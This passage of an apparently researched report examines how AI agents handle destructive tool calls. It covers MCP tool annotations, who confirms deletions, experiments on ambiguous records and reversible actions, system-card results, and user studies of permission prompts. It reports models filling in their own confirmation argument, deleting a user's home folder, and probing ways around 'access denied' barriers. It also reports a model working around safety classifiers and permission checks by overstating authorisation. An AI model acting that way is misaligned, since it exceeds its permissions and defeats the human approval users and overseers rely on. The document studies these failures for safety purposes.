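(The 38% follows from the paper's other figures.) Leaving out the publisher makes labelling look much rarer but hardly changes the last two rows. The most common combination in the full collection, which marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, falls from 39.9% of tools to 7.3%. Tools with no labels become the largest group, at 47.2%.

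The 3.1% counts only tools that their servers declared destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not check these declarations against what the tools do, so an unlabelled tool that erases databases is not counted. They also left out servers without a remote address, because listing those servers' tools would have meant running their code. The census therefore largely misses programs that people install on their own computers, where a deletion tool can reach personal files.

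### Who asks before a destructive call

Even an accurate label protects users only if a program acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the two places where software could stop a destructive call and consult the user. The client program can show an approval prompt before it sends the call. Alternatively, the server can answer the call with a question, which the client passes to the user. This feature, called elicitation, works only if the client supports it.

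To study servers, the researchers drew 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. They read the code without running it. A program picked out tools that looked destructive, and language models classified a sample of 366, of which 269 were destructive. A full check of 40 repositories showed that the program had missed most of the destructive tools, so the researchers corrected their estimates to account for them.

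| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has the label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if possible, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

The first two rows add up to the study's main estimate for servers, which is that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between labelled and unlabelled tools within that 90% is much less certain, since the interval for the unlabelled share runs from 43% to 88%.

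Yao and colleagues use "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does, to include tools that send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, as well as those that irreversibly delete or overwrite data. The language models that classified the tools somewhat overused the label. Two people checked 60 of the classified tools and disagreed with the models about five, all of which they considered reversible or harmless, such as one that renames a project. They agreed with the models about the form of confirmation for 58 of the 60, so the findings on confirmation look more reliable than the classification of tools as destructive or harmless.

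The researchers traced the default behavior of 41 popular open-source client programs, including 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. They found no approval step in 32 of them, including all 16 kits. Seven programs show an approval prompt before ordinary tool calls, one leaves the decision to a language model, and one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, bases it on the annotations. In the other 39 programs, a destructive label changed nothing, because the program either showed a prompt regardless of the label or never showed one.

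This seems hard to reconcile with the March blog post, which calls approval prompts the most common use of annotations. Both could be true if programs rarely use annotations for anything. The post may also refer to commercial programs, which Yao and colleagues could classify only from their documentation. The figures for software kits also need careful interpretation, since a kit's maker may expect developers to add an approval step, and 12 of the 16 kits let them do so.

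Server and client developers often leave it to each other to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions for a server that controls the mapping program QGIS explain that it skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Outreach's page advises that the client program "should prompt" when a tool is labelled destructive. Even servers that do ask the user seldom require an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the client program can't pass on the question, 30 of them go ahead, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

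### Fewer unapproved calls, more prompts

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. By default, a destructive call would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. They then calculated the effects of three changes.

| Rule | Destructive calls with no approval | Destructive calls the server refuses | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
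|---|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless a label marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

All the figures are shares of tool-and-application pairs, so they don't show how often users would encounter each outcome. The last column covers tools that the researchers' program flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be.

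Relaying servers' questions would achieve little because so few servers send any. Making every tool refuse would eliminate unapproved calls, but most deletions would then fail. These would include many that the user had already approved in the application, because a server can't see that approval.

Asking users to confirm every tool that isn't labelled harmless would close most of the gap and would follow the protocol's own defaults. It would also add many unnecessary prompts, and people who see too many may stop reading them and miss one about a deletion. Developers could reduce the number of prompts by accurately labelling their harmless tools, such as search.

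The remaining 5.4% consists of calls to tools that the researchers counted as destructive but whose developers had labelled read-only or non-destructive. Some of these labels are presumably false, but others may be correct by the protocol's definition, since a tool that sends messages can properly have `destructiveHint: false`. The true share of unapproved calls under this rule is probably higher, because the 5.4% leaves out the destructive tools that the program missed. Including them raises the figure for all 41 programs to at least 10.6%.

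### When the model confirms its own call

About 9% of destructive tools have a confirmation step that the model can complete alone. Usually this is an extra argument. If `remove_item` had one, the core of a request might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "remove_item",
  "arguments": { "item_id": "fld_2041", "confirm": true }
}
```

The server rejects the call if `confirm` is missing or false. But the model writes the arguments, so it can set `confirm` to true without asking anyone.

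Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that stored notes. They asked agents running in one application and four software kits, in their default settings, to delete a note called "old draft". In all five, the model supplied the confirmation and the server deleted the note. In a larger set of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included `confirm=true` in its first call for the requested deletion in 135 of 160 cases. It did so before the server had asked for confirmation and without consulting the user.

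The user had requested these deletions, so the model wasn't defying anyone. But `confirm` makes it look as if the model decided twice when it decided only once. If it had chosen the wrong note, it would have confirmed that deletion too. Prisma's consent variable has the same weakness, although its error message at least tells the agent to stop and ask. A `confirm` argument may still make a model reconsider, but a developer who needs a person's approval has to get it through something the model can't fill in.

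### The current standard and proposals for new labels

The July 2026 version of the standard did not settle who should ask a person to approve a tool call. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a program can follow the protocol without showing any prompt. Yao and colleagues point out that the standard also leaves open whether a server should proceed or refuse when the client program can't pass the server's question on to the user. They suggest letting client programs declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers would need to refuse only when nobody had asked for it.

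Several people have proposed additional annotations. In April 2026 the maintainers set up a group to consider them together, led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four draft proposals for discussion:

- checks before a tool call runs
- labels for trust and the sensitivity of data
- a more comprehensive set of annotations
- preferences about which model should use a tool

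The group can make recommendations but can't change the standard. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a draft proposal has a sponsor and is still in informal review. In a copy of the protocol's proposal list whose newest entry is from October 2026, no accepted or final proposal adds a new label for tools.

Two of the ideas under discussion could help with deletion. One is to allow labels that change from one call to the next, which might let a server distinguish `permanent: true` from `permanent: false`. The other is in experimental code for the proposal on trust and sensitivity, where a pull request by kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would let servers declare how severe a tool's outcome is. Severity differs from permanence, though, since erasing a shopping list is permanent but minor, and moving a company's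 accounts to the trash on the day of an audit is serious even though it can be undone.

The March blog post suggests testing any new label by asking what a client program would do differently because of it. A label for reversibility would pass, since a program could let an agent move files to the trash freely and ask the user only before erasing them permanently. Even without a standard label, MCP already lets developers attach their own fields to a tool under `_meta`, and a company that controls both the client and the server could record a recovery window there. Ordinary client programs would ignore the field because they aren't written to interpret it.

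According to the post, businesses want a richer set of labels, while developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to restrict what the agent can reach. As of March, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so even users who were asked to approve a tool call would not have seen how the developer had labelled the tool.

### What OpenAI's directory requires

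Developers must label a tool to list it in the directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Plugins* guidelines require correct annotations and a detailed justification for each, and warn that incorrect or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. *MCP submission blocked*, a post by a developer stuck on the submission form, quotes an error message requiring every tool to have `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` set to true or false. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, also a developer's post, describes `idempotentHint` as optional.

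OpenAI therefore doesn't let developers rely on the protocol's cautious defaults. Its form also requires a `destructiveHint` for read-only tools, where the label has no meaning. This requirement may explain some of the meaningless labels in the July census, although Trofimov and Novikov did not investigate why developers set them.

OpenAI also checks whether the labels are true. It had rejected a submission from the developer who asked for clarification because one or more annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour. OpenAI's *chatgpt-app-submission* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that help developers prepare a submission, warns against inferring behaviour from a tool's name. The agent has to read the code, including other modules if necessary, to find out whether the tool deletes or changes anything. This partly answers Spahr-Summers, because someone other than the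 server's developer has a reason to check the label. The protection is weaker for a remote server, whose developer can change the code after the review.

The guidelines cover more than labels. Side effects "should never be hidden or implicit", which would rule out a tool that also deletes related items without disclosing it. OpenAI may reject a plugin if a tool's description leaves its behaviour unclear. Destructive actions also need "clear labels and friction", such as confirmation. However, the guidelines don't specifically require a developer to explain whether a deletion is permanent or how long a user has to reverse it, so a correctly labelled tool could still be described only as "Delete a project".

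OpenAI tells developers that listings and approvals from Anthropic's marketplace for Claude don't transfer to its own directory, so a developer who wants to offer the same deletion tool in both has to submit it to each company.

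## How models respond to what descriptions say

Most client programs ignore labels such as `destructiveHint`, but a tool's description goes to the model itself, so better wording could change what an agent deletes. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on a limitation stated in a tool's description. Older models mostly ignored it. The newest ones became more careful, but a similar warning in the tool's reply had a much larger effect.

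### Two reservations for Sophia Silva

In the study's running example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent has separate tools for searching reservations, reading their details and cancelling them. Its instructions state only its role as a travel assistant. In the difficult version, two reservations match the request equally well, so the agent should ask which one the user means before it cancels anything.

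Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like this one and ran each five times per model in every condition. They tested 36 earlier models from many companies, plus three that were among the newest in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 astra and GPT-6.1 sol. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent went ahead with the action.

| What the search tool does | Earlier models | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 astra | GPT-6.1 sol |
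|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record matches, and the tool returns it | 80 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Two match; the tool returns the first, with no warning | 79 | 100 | 96 | 93 |
| The same, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 68 | 81 |
| The same, with a note in the search result | 79 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Two match; the tool returns the first and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two match; the tool returns both | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

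The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to wording. The newest models still acted in 38 to 81% of runs when the limit was stated only in the description, but in only 3 to 14% when there was a note in the result. The earlier models acted at about their usual rate in both cases.

The description in this experiment belonged to a search tool rather than a deletion tool, and its warning differed slightly from the one in the note. The description contained the sentence "Returns only the first matching reservation." The note contained the same point and an extra sentence, "Other reservations may also match." The model also saw the note just before making its decision, next to the reservation it was about to cancel. The extra sentence, the timing or the position could each explain the difference in results, and the experiment does not separate them. A description that stated the consequence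 might have worked better.

The earlier models seem to have failed in two ways. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues asked 35 of them how many reservations matched. When only the description mentioned the limit, 30 answered "one" at least 70% of the time, as if they had not read it. When the result mentioned the limit, most models answered that there might be more, yet most of those still cancelled in most runs. Clearer wording might fix the first kind of error, but it would not fix the second, because those models already had the information.

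### What a fixed description cannot convey

A description is the same whether one reservation matches or two, so it can make an agent more careful in general but can't make it ask only when more than one matches. The note in the result was also the same in both situations, and with it the newest models acted in only 4 to 13% of runs even when a single reservation matched.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $w$ and $w'$ be two situations that share the user's request and the agent's standing instructions, and let $\alpha_w(\pi)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ acts in situation $w$ before asking its first question. Then

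$$|\alpha_w(\pi) - \alpha_{w'}(\pi)| \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_w^{\pi}, P_{w'}^{\pi})$$

Here $P_w^{\pi}$ is the probability distribution over everything the agent might read up to that point, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If the agent's tools return the same results in both situations, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent must act equally often in both. The proof goes one step at a time. The agent starts from the same text, so it makes the same first move with the same probability and gets results from the same distribution, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

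The same reasoning applies to the forty documents in folder `fld_2041`. Adding "Also deletes everything in the folder" to the description of `remove_item` would be accurate and useful, but the sentence would be equally true of an empty folder. To find out that this folder holds forty documents, the agent needs a count or a list.

When given only a count of matching reservations, the newest models looked up the second one every time and never cancelled. Earlier models went ahead in 8.4% of the 855 runs in which they had opened the second record, and in 73.9% of the 2,025 in which they had not. This comparison does not prove that looking made the difference, because more cautious models may be more likely to look. But raising the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share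 in which it went ahead from 95% to 3%. At high effort, it still went ahead nearly every time when only one record matched.

The researchers also tested a rule in the agent's instructions to ask the user whenever a description fits more than one record. When the count was visible, the rule cut the earlier models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But with the rule, 16 of the 36 models acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the tool listed the only matching record. Only seven models applied the rule as intended, acting reliably when one record matched and much less often when two did.

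### The same warning in a longer task

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request, and placed that customer first in the shop's records, so the lookup tool returned the wrong account. Thirteen earlier models each worked through 87 tasks, which gave 1,131 conversations per condition. The table shows the number of conversations in which an agent changed the wrong customer's account without first questioning whether it was the right one.

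| Change to the lookup or instructions | Conversations with an unquestioned change to the wrong account |
|---|---|
| None | 211 |
| Description adds "Returns only the first matching user id" | 216 |
| Instructions add the rule about asking | 189 |
| Search result adds a note | 178 |
| Search returns every match | 19 |

The sentence in the description made no useful difference. The note did little better, even for new models. In 40 conversations each, it reduced wrong-account changes from 11 to 9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 7 to 5 for GPT-6.1 sol. The effect was far smaller than in the reservation task. One possible reason is that the shop's written policy lets agents identify a customer by name and zip code, so an agent that ignored the note could still believe it had followed the rules.

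Another version of the lookup withheld both accounts until the customer gave a street address that matched one of them. No agent then changed the wrong account, which the design guarantees if the customer answers truthfully. The agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer, so the check had little effect on completion for customers who knew their address.

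### Describing an action as reversible

In the reservation task, the cancelling tool's description included the words "This action is permanent and cannot be undone." Whenever the earlier models cancelled a reservation without asking, they had been given this warning. Zhao and colleagues also tested 13 of these models with a description that said the user's record could be restored "at any time" and named a restore tool, which the researchers added to the agent's tool list.

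Several models that had previously held back went ahead when the setup changed. In one variant, the user asked for an unambiguous cancellation and then for the ambiguous one, with both matching reservations in view. Four models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the tool was reversible. Three models acted 29 to 38 points more often when the search tool returned only the first match and its description stated that limit.

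It is reasonable for an agent to act more readily when the action is reversible, since a mistake does less harm. Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may act despite an unresolved doubt if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Twelve of the 13 models acted at least sometimes when the count in the search result included a second record, but 11 of those 12 mentioned another match in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. The user could have reversed the cancellation but often had no reason to think it was wrong.

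This makes it somewhat risky for a description to say only that a deletion is reversible. A recovery window protects people only if someone notices the mistake before the window closes, and the agent may be the only one who can notice. The window in the experiment never closed, but most real services have a deadline for recovery. The researchers did not run the reversible version on the newest models, which might report doubts more often.

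"Can be undone" may also promise too much. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact reversal:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent responsible can put it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

In one test, another person edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the merge method left the file for someone to sort out. A `restore_item` tool that put back an old copy of a shared document could also erase other people's work, even though its name and description were accurate.

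People can also disagree about whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 MCP tools and classed 31 of them as exactly restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 that included all 31, and put only two in that class. This was a weak check, because he co-wrote the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. Some of the changes also depended on how strictly he treated outside observers. Still, a developer working alone on a single tool could easily be too optimistic.

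Leaving out the information would be worse, because an agent that doesn't know about a restore tool can't use it or tell the user about it. Lemkin gave up on his Replit database for a time because the agent told him it was unrecoverable. An honest description should say that a deletion is reversible, state the deadline, and list anything that restoring won't bring back. But that statement isn't sufficient reason to let an agent delete things without asking. Waghmare and Sufi write that a reversible action "can still cause serious harm" before anyone has reversed it. They are discussing actions that someone can compensate for, such as a payment followed by a refund, but the point applies equally to a deleted booking system that comes back a day later.

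### The folder that the user says is empty

In a second set of tasks, closer to the deletions described earlier, a user asks an agent to "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'" and adds that it is empty, but the search result shows an item count of 1. The deletion tool's description warns that the action is permanent but omits what happens to the folder's contents.

Zhao and colleagues tested 31 earlier models on 16 tasks of this kind, with and without the user's remark. The figures below show the percentage of runs in which the models went ahead, averaged over the 27 models that reliably acted when the remark was true.

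| | Nothing inside | One item inside, shown as a count | One item inside, listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says it is empty | 95 | 28 | 29 |
| User says nothing about the contents | 83 | 67 | 69 |

The user's remark made the models much better at telling the two cases apart. Without it, they deleted about two-thirds of the folders that had something in them. The researchers do not count these deletions as errors, because the user asked for them and claimed nothing about the contents. But the outcome is the same for someone who has forgotten what is in a folder. The remark seems to have given the models something to check against the record. They also opened the list of contents about three times as often when the user made the remark. The three newest models all refused every time the remark was false.

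A count worked as well as a full list, unlike in the reservation task. The item belonged to the folder the agent was about to delete, whereas the second reservation was a separate record the agent had to look for.

A user's remark can also make models less cautious. When the researchers added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request, 18 earlier models that reliably acted on a single record cancelled despite a count of two in 78% of runs, up from 65%. One of them, GLM-4.7, went from 9% to 95% and almost stopped opening the second record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier models check claims about the record they are handling, but accept claims about other records without checking unless those records are in view.

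### Edited descriptions and the choice of tool

Other experiments show that wording affects which tool a model chooses. Wang and colleagues, whose survey found hundreds of descriptions with missing side effects, also introduced defects into descriptions and measured how the model's choices changed. Defects in functionality, which covers what a tool is for and when to use it, had the largest effect, at 11.6%, followed by defects in accuracy, at 8.8%. When several servers did the same job, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

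A clear description can therefore lead models to choose a tool more often, but developers have only a weak incentive to describe side effects, which matter most in a deletion. The researchers classed side effects under completeness, which influenced the models' choices less than functionality or accuracy did, so adding a sentence about what else a tool deletes may do little to increase its use.

Wording can also lead a model to choose an unsuitable tool. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested empty praise, such as calling a weather tool "world-class". Several such phrases together raised one small model's rate of choosing a tool from 16% to 51%, even though the tool's numeric limit was too low for the task. Praise never drew choices toward a tool that covered the wrong subject, so the model was still taking meaning into account. List order had a larger effect than praise. When two tools had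 identical listings, the first one's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude tended to pick the second. Order might also affect the choice between `delete_message` and `trash_message` on a server that offers both, though their names give a model more information for telling them apart.

Poor wording can also reduce an agent's success. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing a tool's description harmed the model Hunyuan-3-High more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, each of which lowered task success by about five percentage points. The comparison covers 67 changes to 25 tasks, only 16 of which the model had solved before the changes, so the ranking could easily differ for another model.

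Some developers have automated the rewriting of tool descriptions. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) describes earlier methods that call a tool, record what happens and have a language model revise the description. With a deletion tool, those trial calls would have to delete something, and unless the program also tried to restore it, they wouldn't show whether restoring works. *AT-AT* (2026) presents a system that can change a tool's code as well as its description, and so improve what the tool returns. The results from the reservation task suggest that improving what the tool returns would help more with risky actions than adding another sentence to the description.

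### The missing test of a permanence warning

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the words "this cannot be undone", and no other published test appears to either. Zhao and colleagues came closest, but they changed the sentence and added a restore tool at the same time, so their models might have become bolder because of the wording, the tool or both.

| Description of the action tool | No restore tool | Restore tool available |
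|---|---|---|
| "Permanent and cannot be undone" | Tested | Not tested; would be false |
| "Can be undone at any time" | Not tested; would be false | Tested |
| No mention of either | Not tested | Not tested |

The bottom row is the important gap, because `remove_item` and many published tools have descriptions of that kind. Comparing the first and third cells in the left-hand column would show how much a permanence warning alone changes an agent's behaviour. Researchers could do this with the existing tasks by deleting one sentence from the tool description.

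There are hints in both directions. Claude Opus 5.5 explained its decision not to cancel partly by writing that "cancelling can't be undone", so it had at least registered the warning. Like the confession at PocketOS, this is weak evidence. But a warning about permanence is of limited use to an agent that is sure it has the right record. The earlier models had the same warning and still cancelled in 79% of runs when the search gave them no sign of a second reservation.

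### Scores on avoiding destructive actions

AI companies test new models for destructive behaviour and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. These tests measure how careful a model is overall and do not vary the tools' descriptions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports a test in which the model has to finish a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes and data. Higher scores are better.

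| Model | Avoids overwriting the user's data | Avoids it and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

For earlier models, OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt to keep this score high. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so part of the small drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol may come from removing them. After the release, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, The Decoder reported. The model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the path to the user's home folder, and accidentally erased the folder. As with the stray tilde in the Docker case, the problem was what a short piece of text referred to.

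OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) uses a different test, set in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. The figures are percentages of destructive actions, so lower is better.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a confirmation policy | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| With a confirmation policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

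The confirmation policy sets out when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. It is good evidence that text can prevent destructive actions, at least for models trained to follow that kind of text. A tool description lacks this advantage unless models are trained to follow it too. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

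The same card includes a test of how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and none of OpenAI's other safeguards was active. Madden's claim that warnings don't work on agents is too strong for GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, but a developer could not rely on a warning that the model ignores in about one run in five.

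Anthropic's findings are more mixed. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, the model was the best-aligned Anthropic had released, but reckless behaviour, including destructive actions, was the main concern about its alignment. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7.

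A month later, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took such actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware then that the actions were transgressive. If that is right, a clearer description would not have prevented them, because the model did not lack information.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a model that is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 either worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. A model that does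 this could also set a consent variable like Prisma's without the user's consent.

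## What people expect an agent to be able to delete

Even a careful model works with whatever access a person has given it. That person can misjudge what the agent can delete, both when connecting a tool or account and when approving a particular call. User studies suggest that people read little of the text they see at either moment, and that many approve deletions they never asked for.

### Connecting a tool and approving a call

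Someone connecting a tool decides what the agent may do later, usually without a particular file in mind. The PocketOS founder made his mistake at this stage, when he created a token for managing domains without realising it could also delete volumes. Someone approving a call is deciding only on that call, but often sees just a tool's name and arguments, or a command.

| | Connecting a tool | Approving one call |
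|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | What the agent may do from now on | Whether this action goes ahead |
| Text the person may see | The service's name, tool descriptions or a list of permissions | The tool's name and arguments, or a command |
| Text for `remove_item` | "Removes the item with the given ID." | `remove_item`, `fld_2041` |
| What is often missing | Which items the agent might delete, and whether it will ask first | What the ID or path refers to, what else goes with it, and whether anyone can restore it |

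The exact text depends on the client program, and many programs never ask for approval at all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval was involved in 80 reports, some of which may also be among the 31. These included cases where users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. People file reports when something bothers them, so these counts don't show how often ordinary prompts mislead anyone.

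*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals and open-source systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer users only one alternative to constant permission requests, which was to let an AI system judge the actions. Users could not always control how it judged them.

### Beliefs about trash, copies and permanence

People bring ideas about deletion from the software they already use. Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018), in *If I press delete, it's gone*, interviewed 22 people in Germany and asked them to draw what happens after someone deletes an email or a social media post. Four of them described only what happens on the screen. The other 18 knew that something also happens on the company's computers, though they were often vague about what.

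| Belief expressed during the interview | Participants (of 22) |
|---|---|
| The service keeps the data after deletion | 14 |
| The data is gone after deletion | 14 |
| Copies remain elsewhere, for example with the recipient | 10 |
| Data is permanently deleted only once it is deleted from the trash | 7 |
| Complete deletion is impossible | 5 |

The first two figures add up to more than 22, so at least six people expressed both beliefs, perhaps about different services. The researchers counted what participants mentioned, so some of the others may have known about the trash without saying so.

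Someone who expects deleted mail to go to the trash would be wrong about an agent that calls Gmail's `messages.delete`, which skips the trash and deletes the message permanently. A person who thinks deletion is always immediate and final could give up on a message that is still in the trash. Both assume that the agent's tool works like the delete button they know.

Only seven participants mentioned backups, and only three thought companies kept them to help users recover data. Most of the reasons participants gave for companies keeping data concerned the companies' own needs or law enforcement. This view fits what happened to Crane and Grigorev, whose providers had copies that the customers could not restore themselves. That view is safer than assuming that a large company must have a backup the customer can use.

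Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) interviewed 26 cloud storage users for *I feel stupid I can't delete* and traced failed deletions to missing information, an incomplete understanding of how the cloud works, and badly designed controls. Some users coped by deleting data only from certain devices, which did not always achieve what they wanted.

*Usable Assured Deletion in the Cloud* (Ramokapane, 2019) describes two of the situations that interviewers put to participants. In one, a man deletes a file that a friend created and shared with him. In the other, he tries to delete a whole shared folder. Participants had to work out what would happen to everyone else's copy. As the Google Drive calls showed, the answer can depend on who owns each file, which the word "delete" doesn't convey.

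People also want different things from a deletion. Ramokapane, Such and Rashid (2022) worked with four groups of five cloud users for *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need*. They started from the observation that services treat all deletions alike, hiding data for a while before erasing it. Users sometimes want data erased immediately, and sometimes want it to stay recoverable for longer than usual. An agent told to "delete these files" has to guess which the user means, unless the user explains or the agent asks.

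These studies were mainly about privacy, so they reveal more about people's fear that deleted data survives than about their fear of losing data. They are also small, and none involved AI agents.

### Android's permission list

Like people using agents today, Android users in 2011 had to judge a list of technical powers in advance. Their phones displayed an app's permissions only when they were about to install it. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 more to test whether people read and understood this list (*Android Permissions*, 2012).

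The researchers watched the interviewees install an app without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 24 who had installed apps on their own before, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but did not look, and 10 had never noticed them. In the survey, 17.5% claimed to have looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Most survey respondents would not have understood the permissions just by reading the list. Of the 302 who answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, 8 (3%) got them all right. Respondents who said they looked at permissions got 30% of their answers fully correct, only a little better than the 19% for the rest.

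A permission labeled "Modify/delete SD card contents" let an app read and change other apps' files on the SD card, a removable memory card. Only 14 of the 92 people asked about it picked both of these powers and nothing else. Getting both was hard because the label does not mention reading. But only 42% chose "Change other applications' files on the SD card", which the label more or less states. Some of the others may have understood "delete" but assumed that an app could delete only its own files.

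People did better explaining the permissions of an app they used. Of the 17 interviewees who saw the storage permission in such an app, 47% described it correctly. But familiarity did not help much overall, since the average interviewee explained only 39% of an app's permissions correctly.

Felt and colleagues also asked whether the chosen app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, and only 9 of the 25 people answered correctly. Eleven thought an app could when it could not, often because they assumed that a permission for phone calls or internet access also covered texting. Three of the four people whose apps could send messages thought they could not. To rule out an ability, a person has to know that the list would show it as a separate permission, and Crane had the same difficulty with his Railway token.

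The researchers recommended describing risks instead of technical resources. For an agent's tools, that would mean telling people which of their data they could lose. A person connecting a tool also has a harder time predicting how it will be used, because an agent chooses its actions as it works, whereas an Android app's developer had already decided how the app would use each permission.

### How software practitioners decide

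Programmers should be better than most people at predicting what an agent can delete. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. All had used AI agents. The researchers asked the questions about permissions only of the 107 survey respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

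Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what their agents did only partly or not at all. Survey respondents were more confident, and 73% believed they understood fully. Both groups learned mainly by watching and checking. In the survey, 74% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67% looked at its logs or its account of its reasoning.

Learning from examples works well for code, which a programmer can read and correct, but it is a poor way to learn the limits of a deletion tool, because the first informative example may be the loss of something important. An agent may edit files sensibly for months without deleting any, so its user may have had no reason to notice that it can.

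When a request for permission arrives, people look for a few quick signs:

| Response or preference | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access with a clear boundary | 81.3% |
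| Less likely to grant permission to delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never grant permission to delete | 23.4% |

Several of the practitioners interviewed wanted the agent to stay within one file or folder, and 67.3% of the survey respondents were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. Both tests are sensible, but they can fail. The agent that reportedly erased 48,218 project files was working on the task its developer had set. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the user had not intended.

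Risk also made people more careful, with about three-quarters paying closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the C drive, the main disk on most Windows computers. This person prefers to do justified deletions by hand and relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

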